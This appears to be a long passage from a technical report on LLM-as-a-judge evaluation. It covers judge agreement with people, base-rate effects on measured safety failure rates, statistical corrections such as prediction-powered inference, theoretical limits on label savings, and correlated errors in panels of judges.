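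Safety may be especially difficult to compare. *MeditronFO* asked judges which of two medical answers was better on several qualities, without giving them criteria written for each question. Gemma's kappa with clinicians was 0.61 for clinical soundness but 0.31 for safety. The clinicians' agreement with one another on safety was also 0.31, so Gemma's low figure is not clear evidence that it judged safety worse than they did. Their low agreement also makes a single clinician's opinion a poor standard for testing a safety judge.

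### Judging questions that the judge cannot answer

A judge without a rubric or reference answer has to rely on its own knowledge. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick and colleagues, 2025) tested the consequences using 1,200 answers that people had labelled for correctness. Some of the questions came from a new set on business and finance, including one about comparing three ways to account for ownership in another company.

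The judges graded much better on questions they could answer themselves. Overall agreement with people can hide this difference. Suppose a judge can answer 80% of the questions and grades those with 95% accuracy, but grades the rest with only 55% accuracy. Its overall accuracy is 87%, although it does little better than guessing on the questions it can't answer.

A correct reference answer written by a person largely solved the problem. The quality of the reference mattered more than the strength of the judge. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, agreed with people more often when given good human-written references than the much stronger GPT-4o did when given model-written ones. An evaluator with a limited budget may therefore gain more by paying an expert to write reference answers than by using a more expensive judge.

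This matters for fewer questions now that models are stronger. The best judges of 2026 do far better than GPT-4o on JudgeBench, so many of the questions GPT-4o got wrong would probably not be difficult for them. But developers write harder tests as models improve, and they most need to evaluate new models that may know more than the judge.

Some benchmarks deliberately use an older judge and rely on experts to supply the knowledge it needs. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) uses Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning switched off, to grade leading models on business cases. The judge receives a rubric and material from the instructor's solution. This setup is reasonable when the criteria are specific, but a small judge may have trouble grading a good answer that takes a different approach from the instructor's.

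Legal questions often have several defensible answers. In *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law, three judge models receive a reference solution and instructions to accept a different answer only if it is legally sound. To decide that, they need legal knowledge of their own. The judges also grade three control answers for each case: the correct solution, the solution to another case, and a repetition of the facts. A judge that scores the last two highly is not assessing the law. The controls do not test whether a judge would recognise an original but valid argument.

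Studies comparing model graders with experts on legal work have reached different conclusions. In *BriefMe* (2025), experts rated the fairness of scores given to summaries of legal arguments. The model's scores received an average fairness rating of 4.6 out of 5, while the averages for individual human assessors ranged from 2.4 to 4.2. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) found that model graders often disagreed with the official committee on a Polish exam in which candidates write a full legal judgment. Finding a score fair is a weaker test than independently giving the same score, and a summary is easier to check than a judgment. The Polish result comes from a single exam and 2025 models, so it is only weak evidence about current model graders.

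Supporting material helps only if it explains what the judge needs to know. *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (2026) tested judges on financial answers, including 44 that attached the wrong label to a figure. The stronger judge rejected all 44 when it had a data dictionary, which defines each figure. The data without the dictionary made no significant difference. In a later, unplanned analysis of vague questions, the judge passed 28 of 70 wrong answers when shown the data alone, up from 4. That comparison needs repeating, but a correct number in the data may have made a misleading answer look well supported.

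Expert labels can also correct a judge's errors after grading. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model under test, no such correction can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half. A rubric or reference answer could avoid this limit by making the judge more accurate at grading than it is at answering, but experts would first have to write one for every task.

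## Counting safety failures, and correcting the count with human labels

Safety testers often need to know a single model's failure rate, as well as which of two models is better. When failures are rare, as they are in a well-trained model, a judge that is right 95% of the time can report more than three times the true rate. Evaluators can correct the rate by having people label some of the outputs, but at such low failure rates, using the judge this way saves surprisingly few human labels.

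### Why an accurate judge can report the wrong rate

Suppose a chatbot writes 1,000 outputs and 20 of them (2%) are unsafe. The judge has a sensitivity of 95%, so it flags 19 of the 20. Its specificity is also 95%, so it wrongly flags 49 of the 980 safe outputs. In total it flags 68 outputs, or 6.8%, and only 19 of those flags (28%) are right.

Precision is the share of flags that are correct. It depends on both the judge and the base rate, which is the share of outputs that are unsafe. The table shows the same judge at five base rates.

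| Outputs that are unsafe | Outputs the judge flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 95% |
| 20% | 23% | 83% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 50% |
| 2% | 6.8% | 28% |
| 0.2% | 5.2% | 4% |

The judge will still flag about 5% of the chatbot's outputs, however safe the chatbot becomes. If a developer cut the true failure rate from 2% to 0.2%, the measured rate would fall only from 6.8% to 5.2%. Testing more outputs would not help because, as *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) points out, systematic bias does not average out.

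Raw agreement is misleading here too. It is 95% for this judge but would be 98% for one that never flagged anything. Kappa ranks the two correctly (0.41 and 0), but does not measure how far off the reported rate is.

### False alarms at a school software company

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how false alarms overwhelmed analysts at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for teachers and students. The company uses a separate judge for each kind of problem, such as mishandled student safety, factual errors or excessive praise. Analysts read the flagged outputs and decide whether to change the product. Another system moderates live conversations, so a false alarm from a judge wastes staff time but doesn't block a student.

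Over six months, the judges flagged 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations, and a second model did not confirm 94% of those failures. Some of the unconfirmed failures may have been real, since the second model may have been too lenient, but few of the flags were reproducible. One vendor's upgrade to a judge model cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day, and staff had to investigate before they could rule out a real decline.

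The team revised 21 judges. It ran 16 of them three to five times on each output and sent the output to the analysts' main queue only if it failed every run. It also chose a model for each judge, usually Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5.4, and rewrote many rubrics so that only clear or pervasive problems counted. Under the old rubric for excessive praise, for example, a reply failed if it had three encouraging phrases close together, even when the praise was specific and came with corrections.

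The team tested the judges on 2,482 artificial cases that covered a wide range of situations, and on 570 more with deliberately severe failures. Several judges could flag the same case.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags on the 2,482 cases | 4,002 | 88 |
| Flags that were right | 24 | 43 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 48.9% |
| Severe failures caught, by judge | 73% to 100% | 100% |

The results probably overstate how well the new judges perform, because the team tuned them on the same 2,482 cases. Also, people checked all 88 of the later flags, while fixed rules decided many of the earlier ones. This difference may explain why the number of correct flags rose even though most of the rubrics became more lenient. Even if the first audit missed 19 real failures, precision before the changes would have been only about 1%, so the improvement on these cases is still large.

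The study provides less evidence about safety. Of the 43 correct flags, 30 were for replies that broke off early or were malformed. Some judges were tested on only 12 severe cases, and a judge that catches all 12 could still have a true sensitivity as low as 73.5%. Rohlfs and colleagues did not measure how many moderate failures the judges miss, and requiring every run to fail an output makes such misses more likely. This rule is sensible for a company with few analysts, but it makes the judges poorly suited to estimating how often failures occur.

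### How well judges recognise unsafe outputs

Some current judges agree with people on safety questions about as closely as people agree with each other. *SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) asked 16 models for help with research misconduct, such as fabricating data, and had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 judge whether each reply was a refusal. Three people labelled 1,000 of the replies. Kappa with the human consensus was 0.857 for GPT-5.5 and 0.868 for Claude, while kappa between pairs of human labellers ranged from 0.852 to 0.894. The judges showed little sign of favouring models from their own developer. GPT-5.5 counted refusals more often than Claude did, by 0.98 percentage points in OpenAI models' replies and 0.10 points in Anthropic models' replies.

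The conditions were favourable because refusals are usually easier to recognise than dangerous content, and the models refused about half of the misconduct requests, so both labels were common. With equally common labels, a kappa of 0.857 means about 93% raw agreement. If a judge had 93% sensitivity and specificity and only 2% of outputs were unsafe, about four in five of the outputs it flagged would be safe.

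*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results on outputs that open-weight models produced while testers tried to get round their safeguards. People labelled 6,642 outputs that one judge had flagged, and considered only 1,437 of them, or 22%, harmful (the paper's text swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless outputs). On 2,746 of the outputs, half of them harmful, four other safety judges were right only slightly more than half the time on average.

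Safety judges may still do better than chance on ordinary outputs. Every harmless output in this test was one that the first judge had wrongly flagged. If the other four judges tend to make the same mistakes, they will flag nearly everything in such a set and be right about half the time, even if they rarely flag ordinary safe text. The four judges were also older, specialised models. Nobody labelled the outputs that the first judge passed, so the number of harmful outputs it missed is unknown.

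The low precision still matters to safety testers, who often count a safeguard as broken if the judge flags any one of many outputs. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe outputs and its errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 safe outputs. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the testing method that generated very large numbers of outputs went from the highest measured success rate to the lowest once the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision.

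### A shared industry benchmark and the institutes' joint tests

AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, is the closest thing to a shared baseline in safety testing. According to *AILuminate* (2025), several models together grade the responses, and the designers mainly tried to minimise the false-safe rate, which is how often the evaluator passes an unsafe response. They reasoned that most responses from well-trained models are safe, so the evaluator must catch the few that are not. This suits a tester who wants to find failures. But if catching more unsafe responses also means flagging more safe ones, the evaluator will overstate how often a safe model fails.

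AILuminate grades systems relative to the best accessible ones of the day. Because the same evaluator grades them all, this reduces the problem but may not remove it. With the 95% judge from the earlier example, a system that fails 4% of the time gets a measured rate of 8.6%, and one that fails 2% of the time gets 6.8%. The systems are ranked correctly, but a doubled failure rate looks like an increase of about a quarter. The designers also intend to keep improving the evaluator, so a buyer comparing two systems should check that the same version graded both.

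*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint exercise by members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. These national AI safety institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages, including Telugu and Kiswahili. A third model judged the responses, and people at the institutes reviewed its verdicts. The institutes concluded that the judge "shows promise as a baseline evaluator" but that people still had to oversee it, especially where the harm was subtle or the signals were mixed. In several languages, for instance, a model gave a warning and then some of the harmful instructions.

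Most languages had few annotators, who sometimes changed their minds when they saw a response again. The institutes based their published safety rates on the human labels, so the judge's errors did not affect those rates. Otherwise, a judge that is less accurate in Telugu than in English could make a model look less safe in Telugu when it is not. *IndicSafe* (2026) separately compared GPT-4o's safety labels with those of bilingual annotators in South Asian languages and found an average kappa of 0.64.

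A later exercise tested AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, describe tasks in nine languages that could lead an agent to commit fraud or leak private information. Two models judged each attempt, and the institutes calculated a discrepancy rate:

discrepancy rate = tasks where the person and the judge disagree on pass or fail / tasks that the person could assess

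Two features of the exercise probably lower this rate. The annotators could see the judges' verdicts, which may have influenced their own. The rate also excludes tasks that people could not assess, much as the best-known MT-Bench figures exclude ties.

The discrepancy rate also has the same weakness as raw agreement. When failures are rare, an institute that chooses the judge with the lower discrepancy rate could choose one that passes everything.

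### Correcting the rate with the judge's error rates

An evaluator who knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity can work back from the share of outputs it flags to the share that are unsafe. Let p be the true share of unsafe outputs and q the share the judge flags. The flags consist of unsafe outputs that the judge catches and safe ones that it wrongly flags:

q = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

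Collecting the terms that contain p gives

q = (1 − specificity) + p × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

and therefore

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, p = (0.068 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.018/0.90 = 0.02, which is the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

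The evaluator has to estimate the two error rates from human labels. When failures are rare, a small error in the specificity estimate greatly changes the result. The table applies the formula to the same flag rate of 6.8%, with sensitivity fixed at 95%.

| Specificity the evaluator assumes | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|
| 96% | 3.1% |
| 95% (correct) | 2.0% |
| 94% | 0.9% |
| 93% | −0.2% |

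The evaluator needs human labels on about 1,800 safe outputs to estimate a specificity of 95% to within one percentage point. Labelling 1,000 random outputs, without using the judge, would give the failure rate to within about 0.9 points. The correction therefore saves work mainly if the evaluator can reuse the same error rates for many models.

Some evaluators only need to know whether the failure rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) adjusts the limit for the judge's errors instead of correcting the measured failure rate. For the judge in the example, a 2% limit on failures becomes a 6.8% limit on flagged outputs, and the evaluator tests whether the flagged share is below 6.8%. The test also has to allow for uncertainty in the judge's estimated error rates.

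### Judges that accept too much

MagicSchool's judges flagged too many items, but the 14 models that AICET tested at the National University of Singapore flagged too few. They missed more than three-quarters of the invalid feedback on 366 faulty programs that high-school students had written. If 10% of feedback items were invalid, a judge with a sensitivity of 25% and a specificity of 96% would flag only 6.1% of items. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback (53.5%) but accepted the smallest share of valid feedback (83.8%).

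The correction formula's denominator is only 0.21 for a judge with these rates, so any error in the numerator grows almost fivefold.

AICET measured how far each method's estimate of the quality of a model's feedback could be from the human result.

| Method | Largest error |
|---|---|
| Before voting | 17.6 points |
| Majority vote of 14 judges | 14.8 points |
| Invalid if at least 4 of 14 judges object | 2.8 points |
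| Regression using human labels | 1.2 points |

A majority vote helped little because most of the judges accepted bad feedback. Letting four judges overrule the other ten worked much better. MagicSchool's rule works the opposite way, flagging an output only if every run fails it. An evaluator therefore needs human labels to find out which way a judge errs before choosing a voting rule.

The regression estimates each judge's two error rates from human labels on other models' feedback, then uses those rates to correct the results for a new model. The labels for five models took about 200 hours of human work. People had labelled feedback from only six of the 14 models, so the 1.2-point figure comes from few test cases.

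### Prediction-powered inference

Another method corrects the rate without estimating sensitivity and specificity separately. In prediction-powered inference, the judge scores every output and people label a random sample. The evaluator averages the judge's scores on all the outputs, then adds the average difference between the human and judge scores on the sample:

estimate = average judge score on all outputs + average of (human score − judge score) on the sample

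Suppose an unsafe output scores 1 and a safe one 0. The judge flags 6.8% of a very large set of outputs as unsafe, and people label a random 1,000 of them. In that sample, the judge flags 60 outputs and people find 16 unsafe. The human scores are therefore lower than the judge's by an average of (60 − 16)/1,000, or 4.4 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 6.8 − 4.4 = 2.4%. The human labels alone would give 1.6%. The corrected estimate is higher because the judge flagged a smaller share of the sample (6.0%) than of the whole set (6.8%), which suggests that the sample contained unusually few failures.

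Here it raises the figure too much. Most of this judge's flags are false alarms, so a shortage of flags says little about how many failures the sample lacks. A refined version, PPI++, multiplies the adjustment by a weight, λ:

estimate = human average on the sample + λ × (judge average on all outputs − judge average on the sample)

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. The best weight for this judge and base rate is about 0.28, which gives 1.6 + 0.28 × 0.8 = 1.8%. The next table shows how precise each method is in this example when people label 1,000 outputs.

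| Method | 95% margin of error | Human labels needed for the same precision without a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±0.87 points | 1,000 |
| Original method (λ = 1) | ±1.35 points | 410 |
| PPI++ (λ = 0.28) | ±0.75 points | 1,330 |

The original method is worse than ignoring the judge, because the judge's false alarms add more noise than its information removes. PPI++ helps, but only as much as labelling another 330 outputs would.

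Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, uses the same reasoning to plan studies. A study that would need n human ratings without a judge still needs at least n(1 − r²) with one, where r is the correlation between the human ratings and those predicted from the judge's. With r² = 0.7, a study that would need 200 human ratings needs only 65 if the judge rates 2,000 items, but adding more judge ratings can't reduce that below 60. In the safety example, r² is only 0.25, so the minimum for the same study would be 150.

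Evaluators with very few human labels can make their estimates a little more accurate by accepting some bias. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, keeping those error rates within a range that the human labels make plausible. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods. A version that also grouped outputs by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%. If most of the error is random, a 30% reduction has about the same effect as using 1.4 times as many labels.

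### When one correction serves two models

Reusing a judge's error rates for several models would save the most labels, but it assumes that the judge is equally accurate on all of them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this assumption on multiple-choice questions with known answers. The table shows the estimated lead of Google's Gemma 3 12B over Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets.

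| Estimate of Gemma's lead | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Formula, same error rates for both models | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Formula, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++ | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

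In biology, Gemma was better, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded any lead for Gemma. The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), which is 0 for a judge that ignores the answers and 1 for a perfect judge, was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Using separate error rates for the two models removed the bias towards Qwen but left an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead, and its interval narrowly missed the true value.

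In mathematics, J was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, and the interval for the difference included zero. Correcting both models' results with shared error rates still gave Qwen a clear lead that did not exist, although an evaluator might have thought the interval justified sharing them. Fiedler therefore recommends reporting the judge's error rates for each model and making weaker claims when those rates are high or differ between models.

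This is a serious problem for a shared safety judge, because its users would want to publish one pair of error rates and apply it to every new model. They would need some human labels for each new model just to check that the published rates still hold.

The UK AI Security Institute has a method that estimates such differences along with the result. UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* describes the use of Bayesian generalised linear models, which express an outcome as a weighted sum of possible causes. For two models graded by people and by a judge, the sum could be

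log-odds of a pass = β₀ + β₁G + β₂M + β₃GM

G is 1 if the judge gave the grade and 0 if a person did, and M is 1 for the newer model and 0 for the older one. β₂ measures the difference between the models when people grade them, and β₁ measures how much more lenient the judge is than people on the older model. β₃ shows whether that leniency changes for the newer model, as it would if the judge favoured models from its own family.

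The method gives a range of plausible values for each quantity and also works for scores out of 10 or counts of mistakes. But it can separate a judge's leniency from a model's quality only if people have graded some outputs from both models. With few human grades, the range for β₃ will be wide, so the evaluator can at least see that the comparison is uncertain.

### The limit on how many labels a judge can save

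There is a mathematical limit to how much any of these corrections can save. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt's *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that a judge can multiply the value of the human labels by at most

1 / (1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct labels. If the judge agrees with the correct labels at least half the time, but no more often than the tested model succeeds, r² cannot exceed one half. The multiplier is then at most 2, which is why correction can save no more than half the human labels.

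This condition makes sense because if a model succeeds 90% of the time, a judge that passes every output agrees with the correct labels 90% of the time. Measured by agreement, a judge that scores 90% or less is therefore no better than one that ignores the outputs.

The proof assumes that each output is either right or wrong, that people label a random sample, and that the correction is unbiased. It also assumes that the correction uses only the judge's verdicts. Dorner and colleagues extend the limit of 2 to prediction-powered inference with judges that report probabilities, under a similar condition.

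In safety testing, a success is a safe output, so the limit of 2 applies whenever a model's outputs are safe at least as often as the judge is right. A model that is safe 98% of the time meets this condition unless the judge is more than 98% accurate. The table gives the exact limit for the judge with 95% sensitivity and specificity.

| Outputs that are unsafe | Most that 1,000 random human labels can be worth |
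|---|---|
| 50% | 5,300 |
| 20% | 3,700 |
| 5% | 1,800 |
| 2% | 1,300 |
| 0.2% | 1,030 |

As the model becomes safer, the same judge saves less and less human work. At a failure rate of 0.2%, it saves almost none.

The limit also affects tests of what the strongest models can do, since a new model may be better than any available judge. Without correction, a judge that is weaker than the models it scores can reverse their ranking. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Models A and B both get those 80 right, and of the remaining 20, A gets 5 right and B gets 15. The judge marks an answer as correct if it matches its own, so it also gives credit when both are wrong. It scores A at 95 and B at 85, although A got 85 right and B got 95. Human labels can correct this, but the same limit applies to how far the judge can reduce the number of labels needed.

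In experiments, the savings were usually below the theoretical maximum. On MT-Bench and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the multiplier stayed below 2 except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. These experiments used models from 2024 or earlier. Current judges are far more accurate, but so are the models they test, and the limit depends on the judge's accuracy relative to the tested model's.

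A judge with a rubric or reference answer may save more human labels. In the extended result, a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model it evaluates can multiply the effective number of human labels by up to 4 instead of 2.

Evaluators can also avoid the limit by choosing which outputs people label. In the example with 2% unsafe outputs, 28% of flagged outputs are unsafe, but only about 0.1% of unflagged ones are. If people label 500 random outputs from each group and the evaluator weights the results by group size, the 1,000 labels in theory give an estimate as precise as about 5,300 labels from a simple random sample. In practice the gain is less certain, because a sample of 500 unflagged outputs will often contain no failures. Even then, up to about 0.6% of all unflagged outputs could be unsafe, so the evaluator cannot rule out a failure rate well above the estimate.

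*Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) applies a similar idea to software updates. People label outputs only where the old and new versions of a model disagree, and a judge can suggest which disagreements to check first. A biased or outdated judge can waste human labels, but the statistical guarantee still holds, provided that every disagreement has some minimum chance of being selected and that nobody sees a label before deciding whether to request it.

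## Panels of judges: when agreement between models is weak evidence

A panel combines the verdicts of several judges, or of several runs of one judge, usually by majority vote. This may appeal to parties who want a common baseline because no single company's model decides the result, and the other judges can outvote one that makes a mistake if they make their own mistakes on different items. Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, and in one 2026 experiment nine judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. Panels are still useful when nobody knows which judge is best.

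### Majority voting with independent and correlated errors

The case for panels goes back to the French mathematician Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. If each juror is right more often than not, and the jurors' errors are independent, a majority becomes more accurate as the jury grows. Suppose five judges are each right 80% of the time. The majority is right when at least three of them are, which has probability

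10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.942

If the judges always err on the same items, the majority is right only 80% of the time, however many judges vote. Yang, Hou and Yang, who also studied what happens when an evaluator replaces a judge, use a beta-binomial model for the cases in between. Each item has its own probability q that a judge gets it right, and q varies from item to item:

q ~ Beta(ps, (1 − p)s), where s = 1/ρ − 1

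Here p is the judges' average accuracy and ρ is their error correlation. The chance that a majority of K judges is right is then

Σ C(K, k) × B(k + ps, K − k + (1 − p)s) / B(ps, (1 − p)s), summed over k > K/2

C(K, k) is the number of ways to choose which k judges are right, and B is the beta function.

The model assumes that, on an item of a given difficulty, every judge has the same chance of being right and votes independently of the others. When ρ is close to 0, all items are about equally hard. When ρ is close to 1, the judges are either all right or all wrong on nearly every item. The table applies the model to five judges who are each right 80% of the time.

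| Error correlation (ρ) | Majority is right | All five agree | Unanimous verdict is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.2% | 33% | 99.9% |
| 0.2 | 87.2% | 48% | 97.7% |
| 0.4 | 83.3% | 61% | 93.5% |
| 0.7 | 80.7% | 80% | 86.5% |
| 1 | 80.0% | 100% | 80.0% |

At a correlation of 0.7, four extra judges raise accuracy by less than one percentage point. As the correlation rises, unanimous verdicts also become much more common but weaker evidence that the answer is right.

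### One judge voting several times

Yang, Hou and Yang tested panels of repeated runs of one model, using a temperature of 0.7 so that the runs could differ. They recorded whether each run was right on each item, then estimated ρ as the intra-class correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation between items rather than between runs on the same item. On LLMBar, the benchmark with deliberately misleading answers, ρ was 0.944 to 0.972 for the Qwen3 judges and 0.664 to 0.706 for the MiniMax judges.

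The smallest Qwen3 judge was right on 46.3% of items with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Under the jury theorem, a judge that is right less than half the time should get worse with more independent votes, and this one should have fallen to about 43% with five. Its accuracy instead rose by 1.9 points, or eight of the 419 items. The one-vote figure matches the judge's score in the main experiment, which used a lower temperature, so the temperature change may explain part of the rise.

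The comparison across all the repeated-run panels is better evidence. Predictions based on independent errors differed from the real accuracy by a median of 7.8 points on LLMBar and 9.3 on PandaLM, while the beta-binomial predictions differed by 0.8 and 0.4. The beta-binomial predictions fit well partly because the researchers estimated ρ from the same votes, but the fit still shows that correlated errors are enough to explain the missing gains.

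Unsurprisingly, a model tends to repeat its own mistakes, so panels of different models are the more important test. The researchers found that these panels were also less accurate than they would have been if the judges' errors were independent. They gave every judge the same prompt, and differently worded prompts might have somewhat reduced the correlation between their errors.

### Models from different companies make the same mistakes

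Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer. They used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and 14,042 questions and the other with 349 models and 12,032 questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. Random wrong answers would have matched 33% and 13% of the time.

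Random guessing is a low standard, because question writers choose wrong options that look plausible, and people would fall for some of the same ones. A few of the shared errors may also be mistakes in the answer key. But these explanations don't account for all the differences between pairs of models. Models from the same company agreed more on their errors. More accurate models also agreed more, even after the researchers adjusted for company and, where known, architecture. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern when 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions in 1,800 pairs.

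Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, examined how this similarity affects judges. Their measure works like Cohen's kappa, except that it defines chance agreement as the rate at which two independent models with the same accuracy would choose the same option. Two models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly would agree 65% of the time if their errors were independent. If they actually agree 80% of the time, the measure is 0.42.

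Nine judges marked free-text answers by 39 models to 8,707 questions without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after adjustment for accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). For example, Qwen2.5 72B passed 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5 7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama scored 51% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and Qwen2.5 7B scored 41%. Choosing a judge from outside the tested models therefore does not guarantee neutrality.

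In a separate comparison of 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. These models are older, but Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, similarly found that models from different providers shared confident errors more often than expected by chance.

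The clearest measurement of a judging panel comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The standard was the majority label from 100 people. Kohli converted the average error correlation into a number of effective votes:

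n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With k = 9 judges and ρ = 0.391, this gives 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above about 2.6.

| Task | Panel of nine | Best single judge | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first dataset (MNLI) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 2.18 |
| Sentence pairs, second dataset (SNLI) | 77.7% | 84.2% | 2.35 |
| Choosing the likelier explanation (AlphaNLI) | 88.7% | 91.2% | 2.48 |
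| Choosing the better chatbot answer (RewardBench) | 92.7% | 95.5% | 1.99 |

Some of these "errors" are debatable, because a model that disagrees with the human majority on an ambiguous sentence may have given a defensible answer. However, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the items where at least 80% of people agreed. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation. In each of the three most similar pairs, the two judges came from different companies, and Claude and Gemini were the most similar pair.

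Weighting the votes differently recovered little of the lost accuracy. Giving more weight to accurate judges barely helped. A method that accounts for the correlations closed about a fifth of the gap to independent voting on RewardBench, but did worse than a simple majority on AlphaNLI. These results are a reason to be cautious about the advice in Amazon's article to give correlated judges less weight.

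A much larger panel hardly changed the result. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges supplied only 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes on the same three kinds of language task. The panel looked somewhat better at estimating how opinion divides. Its votes matched the spread of the 100 people's labels as closely as labels from 2.3 to 3.75 randomly chosen people would.

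Even low correlation between pairs of judges doesn't guarantee that a vote will help. No vote can produce the right answer if every judge is wrong, and *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) shows that how often this happens cannot be determined from pairwise correlations. On a set of mathematics problems, all 17 models were wrong on the same 5.2% of problems, so no method of choosing among their answers could exceed 94.8% accuracy. By contrast, each of 130 science questions was answered correctly by at least one of 52 models.

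### Choosing judges from different families

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why mixing families may achieve less than evaluators hope. If two judges accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two judges each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8% of false claims, and if the correlation is 0.26, both accept 8.2%. If the correlation stays at 0.36 but each judge accepts only 10% of false claims, both accept only 4.2%. Better judges can therefore reduce shared errors much more than a modest increase in variety.

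The correlations in this example come from the study, which compared pairs of 15 open-weight models. Pairs from the same family had an average correlation of 0.36, and pairs from different families 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted was 9.8% in same-family pairs and 8.9% in mixed pairs. With another method of reading the models' judgments, mixed pairs did slightly worse. Both methods used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, so the exact figures may differ for written verdicts.

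### Three judges and three law students

*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agreement between models is a sign of quality when people disagree, using cases about freedom of expression at the European Court of Human Rights. GPT-5.4 received the facts of each case and wrote a legal assessment. Three senior law students and three model judges (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) then compared its reasoning with the Court's.

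They scored GPT-5.4 from 1 to 5 on how comprehensively it carried out each of four legal steps, with 0 for a missing step, and also scored how concise the whole assessment was. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha within each group and the rank correlation between each judge's scores and the students' average score.

| Criterion | Agreement among students | Agreement among judges | Each judge and the students' average |
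|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.16 to 0.33 |
| Conciseness | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.23 to 0.28 |

Raina and colleagues conclude from the first row that the judges follow a pattern the models share rather than human judgment. The students' scores could also be too noisy to serve as a standard. On comprehensiveness, the students' scores were within one point of each other 87% of the time, but nearly all were high, which left little variation for alpha to detect.

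A rough calculation supports the second explanation. If the correlation between two students is about 0.09, the expected correlation between a fourth, equally noisy student and the average of the first three is

0.09 / √((1 + 2 × 0.09)/3) ≈ 0.14

All three judges did better than that. Even a judge that perfectly measured whatever the students were all trying to measure would reach a correlation of only about 0.48. If the judges measured the same quality as the students, with the noise implied by the judges' alpha of 0.41, the expected correlation would be about 0.31. The actual average was 0.24, so noise could explain most of the weak correlation. The calculation treats alpha as an ordinary correlation, which it only approximates, and the scores cover just 22 different cases.

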